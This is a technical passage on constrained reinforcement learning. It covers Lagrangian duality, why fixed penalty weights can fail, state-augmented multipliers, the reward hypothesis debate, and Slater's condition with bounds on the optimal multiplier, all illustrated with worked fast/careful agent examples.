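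Paternain and colleagues tested this on a grid where an agent has to reach a goal by one of two bridges. The shorter route crosses an unsafe bridge, which the agent must avoid with 99% probability. When the researchers computed the best response to each weight exactly, the duality gap was almost zero. The gap grew when they merged neighbouring squares so that the policy had to treat them alike, and with the coarsest merging the agent could not learn a successful policy.

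They also acknowledge that most networks in use do not satisfy the theorem's assumption. Such a network typically outputs only the mean, and sometimes the variance, of a distribution over actions. If that distribution is a bell curve, the policy cannot split its choices between two widely separated actions, which a constrained optimum may require.

### The multiplier as a price

λ* is the reward lost per unit rise in the floor, as given by the slope of P. In the fast/careful example, this is the 0.6 calculated in the previous section.

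The optimal multiplier λ* can depend on the floor b. For the delivery robot, whose utility counts its working steps, the always-fast policy has V_g = 2.5. A floor below 2.5 doesn't reduce the best reward, so λ* = 0. Between 2.5 and 5, the best reward is 3 − 0.2b, so raising the floor by one unit lowers it by 0.2, and λ* = 0.2. At b = 2.5 the graph of P has a corner where many lines touch it, and every λ from 0 to 0.2 minimises the dual function.

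Because P is concave, the multiplier never falls as the floor rises. Ding and colleagues prove that raising the floor by τ reduces the maximum reward by at least λ*τ. By the same inequality, lowering the floor by τ increases the maximum reward by at most λ*τ. For the delivery robot with a floor of 4, lowering the floor to 2 could increase the maximum reward by at most 0.4. The actual increase is 0.3, because lowering the floor below 2.5 has no further effect.

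A designer can use λ* to judge a floor before adopting it. If λ* is large, a slightly lower floor would allow much more reward. If λ* is 0, the floor can rise a little without reducing the reward, except at a corner of P. But λ* describes the trade-off at the optimum, and an agent given only λ* may behave quite differently from the optimal policy.

### What happens when the weight is fixed

Suppose a designer calculates λ* and trains an agent on the combined reward r + λ*g, with no constraint. In the fast/careful example, the fast action then scores 1 per step and the careful action scores 0.4 + λ.

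| Weight λ | Score of fast | Score of careful | Best policy | V_r | V_g (floor 6) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.59 | 1 | 0.99 | always fast | 10 | 0 |
| 0.60 | 1 | 1.00 | every policy | 4 to 10 | 0 to 10 |
| 0.61 | 1 | 1.01 | always careful | 4 | 10 |

At λ = 0.59 the agent is never careful and violates the constraint by the largest possible amount. At λ = 0.61 it is always careful and gives up 2.4 units of reward for utility that the floor does not require. At exactly 0.6 all policies tie, including the right one, with p = 0.6, and the one that is always fast. A more accurate estimate of λ* does not help, because even the exact value does not determine which policy to choose.

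An optimal constrained policy π* always maximises L(π, λ*). By strong duality D(λ*) = V_r(π*), and L(π*, λ*) lies between V_r(π*) and D(λ*), so all three are equal. But other policies can also maximise L(π, λ*). For fixed λ*, maximising L(π, λ*) is an ordinary decision process, which always has a deterministic optimal policy. So when the constrained optimum requires randomisation, some deterministic policy also maximises L(π, λ*) but does not solve the constrained problem.

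Szepesvári's *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* calls the mistaken inference the "scalarization fallacy" and compares it to rock-paper-scissors. If Bob plays each move with probability 1/3, Alice's expected winnings are zero whatever she does. She still can't safely play rock every time, because Bob could switch to paper. Only the uniform strategy leaves Bob nothing to exploit. In the fast/careful example, p = 0.6 has the same property. An adversary can reduce L by raising λ if p is below 0.6, and by lowering λ if p is above 0.6.

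A fixed weight works when the constrained optimum is the only best policy for the combined reward. For example, a floor of 10 requires the agent to always be careful, and any weight above 0.6 makes it do so.

Paternain and colleagues had described strong duality as a fundamental equivalence between the constrained and weighted problems. The same four researchers qualified this claim two years later in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021). They argue that the two problems have the same optimal value but are not equivalent, because knowing the weight may not be enough to find the optimal policy. *Last-Iterate Guarantees for Online Reinforcement Learning in Structured Constrained MDPs* (Tran, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) repeats the warning and cites robotics work that still uses fixed penalties.

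### The monitoring problem

Calvo-Fullana and colleagues illustrate the failure with an agent that has to monitor two regions, R₁ and R₂, and is rewarded for the share of time it spends in a third, R₀. In the long run, it must spend at least 1/3 of its time in each of R₁ and R₂. From R₀ it must move to R₁ or R₂, and from either of these it can stay or return to R₀.

The solution is to choose each of the two available moves with probability 1/2. The agent then spends 1/3 of its time in each region. No policy can do better, because the two floors leave at most 1/3 of the time for R₀.

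A weighted reward gives the agent 1 for each step in R₀, λ₁ for each step in R₁ and λ₂ for each step in R₂. The best policy depends on the weights as follows:

- If both weights are below 1, the agent returns to R₀ as often as it can, which is half the time. The other half is too little to satisfy both floors.
- If the larger weight is above 1, the agent settles in a region with that weight and never returns to R₀.
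- If one weight is 1 and the other is lower, the agent avoids the region with the lower weight.
- If both weights are 1, every step scores the same, and every policy is optimal.

So the right policy is optimal only when λ₁ = λ₂ = 1, and at those weights every other policy is optimal too. These are the correct Lagrange multipliers, since raising either floor by a small amount takes the same amount of time away from R₀. But because all policies score equally, an algorithm that trains on this reward learns nothing about where to go.

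### Making the multiplier part of the state

The remedy that Calvo-Fullana and colleagues propose is to let the weights change while the agent operates, and to let the agent see them. It has two phases:

1. In training, the agent learns how to act for every combination of state and weights. Its reward is the combined reward for the weights it currently sees. This is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem with a larger state.
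2. In operation, the weights start at 0. After every block of steps, each weight rises if the agent collected too little of the corresponding utility and falls if it collected more than enough. The agent's behaviour changes with the weights.

With one floor c on average utility per step, the update is

λ ← max(0, λ + η(c − average utility in the last block)),

where η is a step size. Apart from the cut-off at zero, λ is proportional to the agent's accumulated shortfall, so it acts as a memory.

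The fast/careful agent shows how this works if its floor is a long-run average of 0.6 careful actions per step. Let η = 0.1, with λ updated after each step and ties going to fast. Each fast step raises λ by 0.06 and each careful step lowers it by 0.04. The agent chooses fast for eleven steps, until λ reaches 0.66, and then repeats the cycle careful, careful, fast, careful, fast. In this cycle it is careful 3/5 of the time, as the floor requires, and earns 0.64 per step, which is the optimum. No fixed weight could produce this cycle. The agent never makes up for its fast start, but the effect of those steps on the long-run average tends to zero.

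Calvo-Fullana and colleagues prove that this method meets every floor in the long run with probability one. Its average reward is at most ηB²/2 below the optimum, where B bounds the difference between utility and floor at any step. The proof assumes that some policy exceeds all floors and that the utility in each block is an unbiased estimate of the current policy's average utility.

The guarantee covers the whole sequence of actions, and no single policy along the way needs to be good. In the paper's simulation of the monitoring problem, with 1,000 blocks of ten steps, the agent kept switching between policies that each violated a floor, while the time average came to 1/3. In another test, an agent had to spend at least 20%, 15%, 10% and 5% of its time in four regions of a square. It met all four floors in each of 100 runs of 200,000 steps.

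In this method, the weights must keep changing after training ends. If an engineer freezes them at any moment, the agent reverts to one of the policies that fail. Methods that adjust λ only during training have a related problem, discussed in the section on learning.

### The reward hypothesis

These examples bear on the reward hypothesis, which the computer scientist Richard Sutton put forward in 2004. The hypothesis is that every goal or purpose can be thought of as maximising the expected total of a single number received over time. If this is right, a constraint can be written more simply as a reward.

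Szepesvári objects that a constrained problem generally has no counterpart among ordinary decision processes with the same states and actions. In the fast/careful example, any reward function assigns one number to fast and one to careful, so the agent's total reward is linear in p. The total is therefore either highest at p = 0 or p = 1, or the same for every p. No reward function makes p = 0.6 the only best choice among stationary policies, whether or not it is a weighted sum of r and g.

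Skalse and Abate (2023), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, prove a stronger result with a stricter definition of a task. They define a task as a ranking of all policies, because training in a complex environment rarely finds the optimal policy, so the reward must also rank the imperfect policies that training does find. They show that if any single reward reproduces a ranking based on several rewards, then a weighted sum of those rewards does too. The result resembles the economist John Harsanyi's theorem that, under certain conditions, a group's utility function must be a weighted sum of its members' utilities.

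A constraint produces a ranking in two parts. Policies below the floor rank by utility, and policies that meet it rank above them, in order of reward. Skalse and Abate prove that no single reward reproduces this ranking except in three cases:

- reward and utility already rank all policies in the same way;
- every policy meets the floor;
- no policy exceeds the floor.

In the fast/careful example, the ranking rises with p up to 0.6, jumps, and then falls. A weighted sum can't match this, because it can only rise throughout, fall throughout or stay level.

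The result depends on the definition of a task. If a task is a single desired policy that is deterministic and stationary, some reward always makes that policy optimal. Skalse and Abate consider this version of the question trivial. They also summarise work by Miura (2022), who defines a task as a division of policies into acceptable and unacceptable ones. Under that definition too, constraints can express strictly more tasks than a single reward.

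Zahavy, Desjardins and colleagues (2021), in *Reward is Enough for Convex MDPs*, study goals that are convex functions of how often the agent visits each state and action. These include constrained problems, imitation of an expert and pure exploration. They show that no stationary reward can express this class of goals, but they recast each problem as a game in which one player chooses the policy and the other chooses the reward. The agent faces an ordinary reward at each stage of the game, but the reward changes between stages.

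### Conditions under which the hypothesis holds

Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, ask which goals a single reward can express. They describe a goal as a preference between probability distributions over histories, where a history is a finite sequence of observations and actions. Their theorem says that a reward based on the latest observation and action, together with a discount factor that may vary in the same way, can represent a preference if and only if it satisfies five axioms:

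- **Completeness:** for any two distributions, the preference favours one or is indifferent between them.
- **Transitivity:** if A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- **Independence:** mixing A and B with the same third option, in the same proportions, does not change which is better.
- **Continuity:** if B ranks between A and C, then some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.
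- **Temporal γ-indifference:** adding the same first step to A and to B multiplies the strength of the preference between them by a factor γ, which depends only on that step.

The first four are the axioms of expected utility theory, which John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern developed in the 1940s. Bowling and colleagues show that constraints can violate both independence and continuity.

A constraint can violate independence. Suppose a risky history has a reward of 1 and a utility of −1, a safe history has a reward of 0 and a utility of 1, and expected utility must be at least 0. Option A gives the risky history half the time and the safe one otherwise, while option B always gives the risky one. A is better because B violates the floor. Now mix each option equally with the safe history. The mixture with A is risky a quarter of the time and earns 0.25. The mixture with B is risky half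 the time, earns 0.5 and just meets the floor, so it is now the better one and the preference has reversed.

For continuity, compare option A with the safe history and the risky history. A is best, the safe history is second and the risky history is worst. Mixing A with even a tiny additional chance of the risky history violates the floor, which makes the mixture worse than the safe history. Without that chance, it is better. At no point is it equally good. (The example printed in the paper uses a history that does meet the floor as its infeasible one. Substituting a truly infeasible history makes the argument work.)

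The violation of independence is closely related to the earlier two-state example, in which the best action in the left state depended on how often the process started in the right state. A floor on an average makes each outcome's acceptability depend on the other outcomes in the average, which independence rules out.

### What defenders can reply

A defender of the hypothesis can accept these results but reject the goals. On this view, a person whose preferences violate independence should reconsider them and state how much reward a unit of safety is worth. A floor does imply odd valuations. In the fast/careful example, raising V_g from 5.99 to 6 makes a policy acceptable, but raising it from 6 to 7 has no value. Independence is a plausible demand on one person choosing between gambles, but it is less plausible for a legal limit on a fleet's average accident rate, where the risk one vehicle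 may take depends on the risk the others take.

Another reply is to enlarge the state, since Szepesvári's objection concerns processes with the same states and actions. If the state includes a step counter, the repeating cycle of three careful and two fast steps becomes a deterministic stationary policy. A reward of 1 for following the cycle and 0 for departing from it then makes the cycle uniquely optimal. But the designer must solve the constrained problem before writing this reward. The reward also ranks other policies poorly, since it penalises an extra careful step as much as an extra fast one.

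Adding memory cannot make a reward represent the full ranking either. By von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, a preference that violates independence has no expected-utility representation, even if the utility can depend on the entire history. Bowling and colleagues find that a larger state can help with some goals that penalise variance, but those goals violate temporal γ-indifference rather than independence.

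A defender can also correctly point out that the agent in Zahavy and colleagues' game, like the one with λ in its state, maximises a scalar reward at every stage. This is why ordinary learning algorithms remain useful. But an engineer still has to specify the floor in the rule that changes the reward.

The most practical fix is to change the objective slightly so that ties disappear. *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) proves that adding a strictly convex regulariser, a term that penalises some occupancy measures more than others, makes the constrained problem equivalent to an unconstrained one with a modified reward. A common regulariser is an entropy bonus, which rewards randomness in the policy's actions.

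Suppose the fast/careful agent receives a bonus of 0.1 times its entropy at each step. For any weight λ, it then has a single best policy, with

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(λ − 0.6)/0.1)).

A weight of about 0.64 gives p = 0.6, so a fixed weight now identifies the right policy. A smaller bonus distorts the original objective less but makes the policy more sensitive to the weight. With a bonus of 0.01, an error of 0.01 in the weight moves p from 0.6 to about 0.36 or 0.80. The bonus also depends on the agent's action probabilities, not just on states and actions, so this solution falls outside the hypothesis as Bowling and colleagues define it.

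Szepesvári concludes that the hypothesis is too narrow for problems with constraints on expected totals, but still recommends that researchers prioritise single-reward problems. Gradient methods developed for a single reward can also solve constrained problems if the algorithm keeps adjusting the weight as the policy changes.

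## Slater's condition: a policy that exceeds the floor

Slater's condition holds when some policy exceeds the floor by a positive amount. It puts an upper bound on λ*, the value that an algorithm searches for by adjusting the weight λ. Without a bound, the algorithm would have to search all the numbers from 0 upwards, with no sensible place to stop.

### The condition and its origin

A constrained problem satisfies Slater's condition if there are a policy π̄ and a number ξ > 0 such that

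V_g(π̄) ≥ b + ξ.

Such a policy is a Slater policy, and ξ is its Slater margin. The largest margin that any policy reaches is

ζ = max over π of V_g(π) − b,

which Vaswani, Yang and Szepesvári (2022), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained MDPs*, call the Slater constant. A problem is feasible if ζ is at least 0, and it satisfies Slater's condition if ζ is above 0. The two properties differ only when the floor equals the highest utility that any policy can collect.

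In the fast/careful example with a floor of 6, V_g is 10p, where p is the probability of being careful. Every policy with p above 0.6 is a Slater policy. The policy with p = 0.7 has a margin of 1, and "always careful" has the largest margin, ζ = 4. A Slater policy need not be a good one. "Always careful" earns a reward of 4, while the optimal policy earns 6.4.

The condition goes back to Morton Slater's *Lagrange Multipliers Revisited* (reprinted in 2014), first circulated in November 1950 as a discussion paper of the Cowles Commission, an American economic research institute. Harold Kuhn and Albert Tucker had just shown how to turn certain constrained maximisation problems into minimax problems, like the contest between an agent and an adversary in the previous section. Slater asked a question underlying this step: if a function h is at least 0 wherever another function f is, when is there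 a single constant u ≥ 0 such that u·f(x) ≤ h(x) for every x?

To see the connection, let f be a policy's utility surplus V_g(π) − b, and let h be its reward gap V_r* − V_r(π), where V_r* is the best reward under the constraint. A policy that meets the floor cannot earn more than V_r*, so h is at least 0 wherever f is. The constant u must then satisfy

u(V_g(π) − b) ≤ V_r* − V_r(π) for every policy π,

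which rearranges to L(π, u) ≤ V_r*. So u is an optimal Lagrange multiplier, and Slater's question is when one exists.

Lecture notes by the economist Kim Border, *Constrained maxima and saddlepoints* (2016), show where the margin enters. For a concave problem, a constrained maximum always comes with two weights μ ≥ 0 and λ ≥ 0, not both zero, such that

μV_r(π) + λ(V_g(π) − b) ≤ μV_r* for every π.

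A constrained decision process is a concave problem in this sense once occupancy measures replace policies. If μ is 0, reward drops out of the inequality and the weights are useless for finding a good policy. A Slater policy π̄ excludes this case. With μ = 0, λ would have to be positive, so at π̄ the left side would be at least λξ > 0 and the right side would be 0, which violates the inequality. So μ is positive, and dividing by it gives an optimal multiplier, λ/μ.

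### An upper bound on the multiplier

Slater's condition also limits the size of the multiplier. Ding and colleagues prove that

0 ≤ λ* ≤ (V_r* − V_r(π̄)) / ξ.

The proof is a chain of four steps:

V_r* = D(λ*), by strong duality,

≥ L(π̄, λ*), because D(λ*) is the maximum over all policies,

= V_r(π̄) + λ*(V_g(π̄) − b), by the definition of L,

≥ V_r(π̄) + λ*ξ, because π̄ has a margin of at least ξ.

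Subtracting V_r(π̄) and dividing by ξ gives the bound. The term λ*ξ is what the Slater policy's surplus utility adds to its Lagrangian value. If λ* were above the bound, that value would exceed V_r*, which strong duality rules out.

The same argument bounds multipliers that are only nearly optimal. If D(λ) ≤ a, then λ ≤ (a − V_r(π̄))/ξ. So λ stays bounded once an algorithm has brought the dual function close to its minimum.

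For the fast/careful agent, "always careful" has V_r = 4 and ξ = 4, so the bound is (6.4 − 4)/4 = 0.6, which equals λ*. The policy with p = 0.8 has V_r = 5.2 and ξ = 2, so its bound is also (6.4 − 5.2)/2 = 0.6. The bound is exact whenever the Slater policy maximises L(π, λ*), as every policy does in this example.

The bound can also be loose. Suppose the agent has a third action, "stop", with r = 0 and g = 1. Stopping is never better than being careful, so V_r* and λ* stay the same. But a designer who knows only that the agent can always stop has a Slater policy with ξ = 4 and V_r = 0, and the bound becomes 6.4/4 = 1.6. If two Slater policies have the same margin, the one with the higher reward gives the tighter bound.

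A designer rarely knows V_r* in advance. Since all values lie between 0 and 1/(1−γ), a cruder bound is

λ* ≤ 1/((1−γ)ξ),

which is 2.5 here. The algorithm of Ding and colleagues keeps λ between 0 and twice this number. *Provably Efficient Representation Learning for Low-Rank CMDPs* (2026) does the same for processes of H steps, where no value exceeds H and the crude bound is H/ξ. The next result explains the doubling.

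### From a penalised error to a violation

Analyses of learning algorithms often end with a bound on a single number that mixes reward and constraint:

V_r* − V_r(π) + C[b − V_g(π)]₊ ≤ δ.

Here [x]₊ is x if x is positive and 0 otherwise, so the second term is the constraint violation multiplied by a penalty C. A small δ does not obviously mean a small violation, because a policy that misses the floor can earn more than V_r*, which makes the reward gap negative and may offset the penalty.

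Ding and colleagues show that this effect is limited. If C ≥ 2λ* and the inequality above holds, then the violation is at most 2δ/C. Let v be the violation. If v = 0, there is nothing to prove. If v is positive, the policy meets a floor that is lower by v, and, as the previous section showed, lowering the floor by v raises the best reward by at most λ*v. So V_r* − V_r(π) ≥ −λ*v, and substituting this into the penalised error gives

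δ ≥ −λ*v + Cv = (C − λ*)v ≥ (C/2)v,

where the last step uses λ* ≤ C/2. Hence v ≤ 2δ/C.

For the fast/careful agent with C = 1.2, which is 2λ*, the policy with p = 0.5 earns 7 and misses the floor by 1, so its penalised error is 6.4 − 7 + 1.2 = 0.6. The bound on the violation is 2 × 0.6/1.2 = 1, which equals the actual violation. With C = 0.5, below λ*, "always fast" misses the floor by 6 but has a penalised error of 6.4 − 10 + 0.5 × 6 = −0.6, so no bound on the violation can be derived from the error.

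The lemma requires C ≥ 2λ*, but the designer does not know λ*. Setting C = 2/((1−γ)ξ) always meets this requirement, because it is twice the crude upper bound on λ*. With γ = 0.9 and ξ = 4, C is 5, and a penalised error of 0.1 limits the violation to 0.04.

### When no policy exceeds the floor

With a floor of b, the fast/careful agent's dual function is 10 − bλ for λ up to 0.6. For larger λ the best response is to be always careful, so

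D(λ) = 4 + λ(10 − b) = 4 + ζλ.

The margin is therefore the slope of the dual function at large weights, and the behaviour of the dual depends on its sign.

| Floor b | Largest margin ζ | D(λ) for λ ≥ 0.6 | Optimal multipliers | Crude bound on λ* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 4 | 4 + 4λ | 0.6 | 2.5 |
| 9.9 | 0.1 | 4 + 0.1λ | 0.6 | 100 |
| 10 | 0 | 4 | every λ ≥ 0.6 | none |
| 10.1 | −0.1 | 4 − 0.1λ | none | none |

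At b = 10, only "always careful" is feasible, so Slater's condition fails. The minimum of the dual function is 4, which equals the best feasible reward, so strong duality still holds. But every λ ≥ 0.6 attains this minimum, so the set of optimal multipliers is unbounded.

The same happens in any problem with ζ = 0 that has an optimal multiplier. No policy has a positive surplus when ζ = 0, so raising λ does not raise L(π, λ) for any π, and D never increases. By weak duality, D also cannot fall below V_r*, so once it reaches V_r*, it stays there for all larger λ.

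Strong duality still holds at b = 10 because the problem is a linear program. For a fixed λ, some deterministic policy is a best response, so D is the maximum of finitely many straight lines, one for each deterministic policy. Such a function attains its minimum if it is bounded below, which weak duality guarantees when some policy is feasible. By the duality theorem for linear programs, this minimum equals V_r*. A finite discounted problem therefore does not need Slater's condition for strong duality, but the condition does provide a bound on λ*.

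When b exceeds 10, no policy is feasible, and D(λ) falls to minus infinity as λ grows. In principle, a multiplier that rises without limit shows that the floor is infeasible, but the rise can be very slow. Suppose an algorithm adds 0.1(b − V_g) to λ after each round. Once the agent is always careful, λ rises by only 0.001 per round at b = 10.01 and falls at the same rate at b = 9.99. If the estimates of V_g are noisy, an engineer could watch either run for a long time without knowing whether the floor is attainable.

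### Constraints that curve

Outside linear programs, the failure of Slater's condition can be worse. Consider choosing a number p to

maximise p subject to −p² ≥ 0.

Only p = 0 is feasible, so the optimum is 0. The Lagrangian is p − λp², which is largest at p = 1/(2λ), and this gives

D(λ) = 1/(2λ) − 1/(4λ) = 1/(4λ).

As λ grows, D approaches the optimum of 0, so there is no duality gap, but no finite λ reaches it. With λ = 100 the best response is p = 0.005, and it stays above 0 for every finite λ. Solving this problem with a penalty would therefore always violate the constraint slightly. In Border's inequality, the weight μ on the objective has to be 0 in this case.

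A constrained decision process with continuous actions can reproduce this example. Suppose an agent with γ = 0.9 chooses a speed a between 0 and 1 at each step, with reward a and utility 1 − a². A floor of 10 forces it to stand still, so V_r* is 0. For a weight λ of at least 1/2, the best response is the speed 1/(2λ), and D(λ) = 2.5/λ, which never reaches 0.

For a floor b up to 10, the best reward is 10√(1 − b/10). Lowering the floor from 10 to 9.9 raises the best reward from 0 to 1, a gain of 10 per unit of floor. Lowering it to 9.999 raises the best reward to 0.1, a gain of 100 per unit. The gain per unit grows without limit as the floor approaches its maximum. With finitely many states and actions, the graph of the best reward consists of finitely many straight pieces, so its slope stays finite even at the maximum floor.

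The multiplier is finite again when some policy exceeds the floor by a margin. At a floor of 9.9, standing still is a Slater policy with margin ξ = 0.1 and no reward, so λ* is at most 1/0.1 = 10, and its actual value is 5.

### Long-run averages

The constrained problem is not always a linear program when long-run averages replace discounted totals. In *Learning Weakly Communicating Average-Reward CMDPs*, Yu, Baek and Lee (2026) study processes with two groups of states. The agent can get from any state in the first group to any other state in that group, and it eventually leaves the second group for good, whatever it does. Assuming only that the problem is feasible, they prove that an optimal multiplier exists and that the minimum of the dual function equals the best reward.

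The difficulty is that the occupancy measures of stationary policies no longer fill a whole polytope. Some points on its boundary are missing, and the remaining set may not be convex. The set does contain the interior of the polytope and all its corners, which is enough for a proof in three steps:

1. The best reward under the constraint is the same for the incomplete set as for the whole polytope. If some policy exceeds the floor, feasible interior points come arbitrarily close to the optimum. If none does, the polytope has an optimal point at one of its own corners.
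2. On the whole polytope, the duality theorem for linear programs applies.
3. For a fixed λ, the Lagrangian is linear and reaches its maximum at a corner. Some stationary policy has that corner as its occupancy measure, so the dual function is also the same for both sets.

Yu and colleagues use Slater's condition only when they design a learning algorithm. Average rewards lie between 0 and 1, so a margin of ξ gives λ* ≤ 1/ξ, and the algorithm keeps λ between 0 and 2/ξ. As in the discounted case with b = 10, duality follows from feasibility alone, and the margin is used to bound λ*.

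They leave open whether duality over stationary policies extends to processes with several groups of states that the agent cannot leave. Kallenberg's three-state example, described earlier, shows that it can fail even when a Slater policy exists. The reward is x, the long-run share of time spent in state 2, and the constraint is x ≤ 1/2. Stationary policies can reach x = 1 or values up to 7/16, but nothing in between. The Lagrangian is x + λ(1/2 − x), which equals 1/2 for every policy when λ = 1. It exceeds 1/2 for the policy with x = 1 when λ is smaller, and for the policy with x = 7/16 when λ is larger. The dual minimum is therefore 1/2, while the best feasible stationary policy earns 7/16. Kallenberg's policy with memory closes this gap.

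### What the condition leaves out

Slater's condition guarantees that a Slater policy exists but does not identify one. Yu, Bae and Lee (2026), in *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation*, make this explicit by assuming that the learner knows the size of the margin but not the policy that has it. This assumption is enough for a proof but odd in practice, because engineers usually find out that a margin exists by finding a policy that has one.

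Slater's condition also does not make an agent safe while it learns. An algorithm that starts with λ = 0 ignores the floor at first, so the fast/careful agent initially moves towards "always fast", however large the margin is. *Toward Optimal Regret in Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints* (2026) uses a stronger assumption to meet the constraints from the first episode. The learner must know a particular policy, possibly a poor one, and upper bounds on its expected costs that are strictly below the limits. The paper distinguishes the margin of this starting policy, which the learner knows, from the largest margin of any policy, which it does not. For example, a fast/careful agent that starts with p = 0.7 knows that this policy has a margin of 1, but cannot yet know that the largest margin is 4.

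A tiny margin satisfies the condition but makes its consequences nearly worthless. The main guarantee of Ding and colleagues says that after T rounds, the average policy misses the floor by at most

(2/ξ + 4ξ) / ((1−γ)²√T).

When ξ is small, the first term dominates. A margin ten times smaller then requires about a hundred times as many rounds for the same guarantee. (The second term grows with ξ, but this does no harm, because a policy that exceeds the floor by 4 also exceeds it by 0.7, and the designer may use the smaller number.)

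*Primal-Dual Representation Learning for Low-Rank Constrained MDPs* bounds the total shortfall over K rounds, and the bound depends on how the margin ξ compares with the largest multiplier its algorithm allows. If the margin is too small, the bound is trivial, guaranteeing only that the total is at most K, or one unit per round. The bound can remain trivial for up to 1/ξ⁴ rounds, which is 10,000 rounds for a margin of 0.1 and 100 million for a margin of 0.01.

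These are weaknesses of particular proofs, and the fast/careful agent with b = 9.9 shows that λ* can be small even when the margin is small. In some other problems, a small margin does make λ* large. Vaswani and colleagues describe a choice between two actions. The first has a total reward of H = 1/(1−γ) and a total utility of b − ζ, and the second has no reward and a utility of b + ζ. The best policy chooses each with probability 1/2 and earns H/2. Giving up ζ of utility allows H/2 of extra reward, so λ* = H/(2ζ), which is 500 when H = 10 and ζ = 0.01.

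When ζ is this small, a small error in estimated utility can noticeably reduce the reward. Suppose the agent underestimates the utility of the second action by 0.002. It then chooses that action with probability 0.01/0.018, about 0.556, and its reward falls from 5 to 4.44. With ζ = 1, the same error would reduce the reward by only about 0.005.

### How mild the assumption is

Ding and colleagues call the condition "mild in practice" because designers usually know a strictly feasible policy in advance. *Provably Efficient Representation Learning for Low-Rank CMDPs* calls it "mild and widely adopted". Both descriptions are right for a single, moderate floor, because the condition fails at only one attainable value of b, the highest utility that any policy can collect, and a designer is unlikely to choose exactly that value.

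A rule that an agent must never do something sets a cost budget of zero, which is a floor of 1/(1−γ) in the terms used here. No policy can exceed that floor, so Slater's condition fails for every absolute prohibition of this kind, even when obeying it is easy. Designers may well choose such a floor, since "never" is a natural way to state a safety rule.

*Offline Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Partial Data Coverage* (2025) gives the standard remedy, which is to lower the threshold by an amount φ. If any feasible policy exists, this creates a margin of φ. But it also weakens the requirement. When the fast/careful agent's floor drops from 10 to 9.9, the agent may be fast 1% of the time. If the original rule was that it must never be fast, the relaxation permits what the rule was meant to prevent. A smaller φ permits less fast behaviour but raises the bound on λ*.

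Several constraints make the condition harder to satisfy, because a single policy must exceed all the floors at once. *Primal-Dual Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints* (2025) measures the joint margin by finding the policy whose smallest surplus over the floors is largest. Suppose the fast/careful agent must collect at least 5 units of careful steps and 4 units of fast steps, out of 10. Taken alone, the floors have margins of 5 and 6. A single policy has surpluses of 10p − 5 and 6 − 10p, and the smaller of these is largest at p = 0.55, where both are 0.5. If the first floor rises to 6, only p = 0.6 is feasible and the joint margin is 0, even though each floor taken alone still has a positive margin. An equality requirement is a floor and a ceiling at the same level, so it never has a positive joint margin.

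Some recent algorithms do not require Slater's condition. *Beyond Slater's Condition in Online CMDPs with Stochastic and Adversarial Constraints* (Stradi, Chiefari and Marchesi, 2025) studies a learner that faces T episodes with random constraints drawn from a fixed but unknown distribution. Both its regret (the total reward it loses compared with the best feasible policy) and its total violation grow roughly as √T, so the averages per episode tend to zero. This holds even if no policy exceeds the floor, and even though safe episodes do not offset earlier violations in the total. If the constraints can change arbitrarily between episodes, the average violation still tends to zero, but the reward guarantee covers only a fraction of the unconstrained optimum.

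*Constrained Online Convex Optimization without Slater's Condition* (2026) has a similar result for a simpler problem, in which a learner repeatedly picks a point from a convex set. With random constraints, the expected regret grows as √T and the expected violation as √T log T.

A learner that may violate the floor slightly does not need a margin, and the assumption is largely a convenience for proofs that rely on a bounded multiplier. If the final policy must meet the floor with no violation, Vaswani and colleagues prove that the data needed grows as 1/ζ², where ζ is the margin, whichever algorithm the learner uses. The assumption is not mild for this stricter goal, because it can hold with a margin as small as one millionth, and the data requirement would then be very large.

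### Estimating the margin from data

*Primal-Dual Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints* notes that the largest joint margin is hard to estimate in practice, but that any positive lower bound on it can be used instead, though the guarantees are then weaker. A designer therefore needs only one policy with a known surplus to provide that bound.

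For a single floor, Vaswani and colleagues estimate ζ itself. They assume a simulator that returns a random next state for any chosen state and action. Their procedure works in rounds:

1. Begin with a trial scale of 1/(1−γ), which no margin can exceed, and halve it in every later round.
2. Draw enough samples to estimate the highest achievable V_g to within the trial scale. This is an ordinary decision process with utility in place of reward.
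3. Stop when the estimate differs from b by at least nine times the trial scale, and return the difference. (The printed version returns the estimate without subtracting b, which must be a slip.)

When the procedure stops, the error is at most one ninth of the number it returns, and so at most one eighth of ζ. The theorem states a slightly looser bound of 0.2ζ. Halving the scale requires about four times as many samples, so the last round uses most of the samples, and the total grows as 1/ζ².

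For the fast/careful agent with b = 6, the procedure tries scales of 10, 5, 2.5, 1.25, 0.625 and 0.3125. To stop at 0.625, the estimated difference would have to be at least 5.625, but it can be at most 4.625. At 0.3125, it has to be at least 2.81, and it is between 3.69 and 4.31, so the procedure stops there.

If ζ were exactly 0, the procedure would never stop, because the estimated difference would always be smaller than the trial scale. No finite number of samples could distinguish a zero margin from a very small one. The procedure is therefore suitable for measuring a margin that the designer already believes exists, but less suitable for finding out whether one exists, unless the designer also limits the number of rounds.

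### Certifying a margin from a fixed data set

A simulator is often unavailable. Latham and Moharrami (2026), in *Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles*, obtain a margin from a fixed set of human judgements. Their policy chooses responses to prompts to maximise the average score that one group of people would give, minus a penalty for departing from a reference policy. The average score from a second, protected group must reach a floor. The data records which response in each pair each group preferred.

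Their certificate starts by estimating the protected group's scores from the comparisons. It then considers the policy that always picks the response with the highest estimated score for that group. The certified margin is

ρ = estimated average score of this policy − floor − error bound.

If ρ is positive, Slater's condition holds with a margin of at least ρ, except in the small fraction of cases where the statistical error bound fails. Suppose the floor is 0.5, the policy's estimated score is 0.62 and the error bound is 0.05. The certified margin ρ is then 0.62 − 0.05 − 0.5 = 0.07.

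A margin certified in this way gives a computable bound on λ*. Like the earlier bound, it is the reward given up divided by the margin. However, the highest estimated objective without the constraint replaces the unknown V_r*, and the numerator includes an allowance for errors in the first group's scores. If the numerator in the example were 0.35, λ* would be at most 5.

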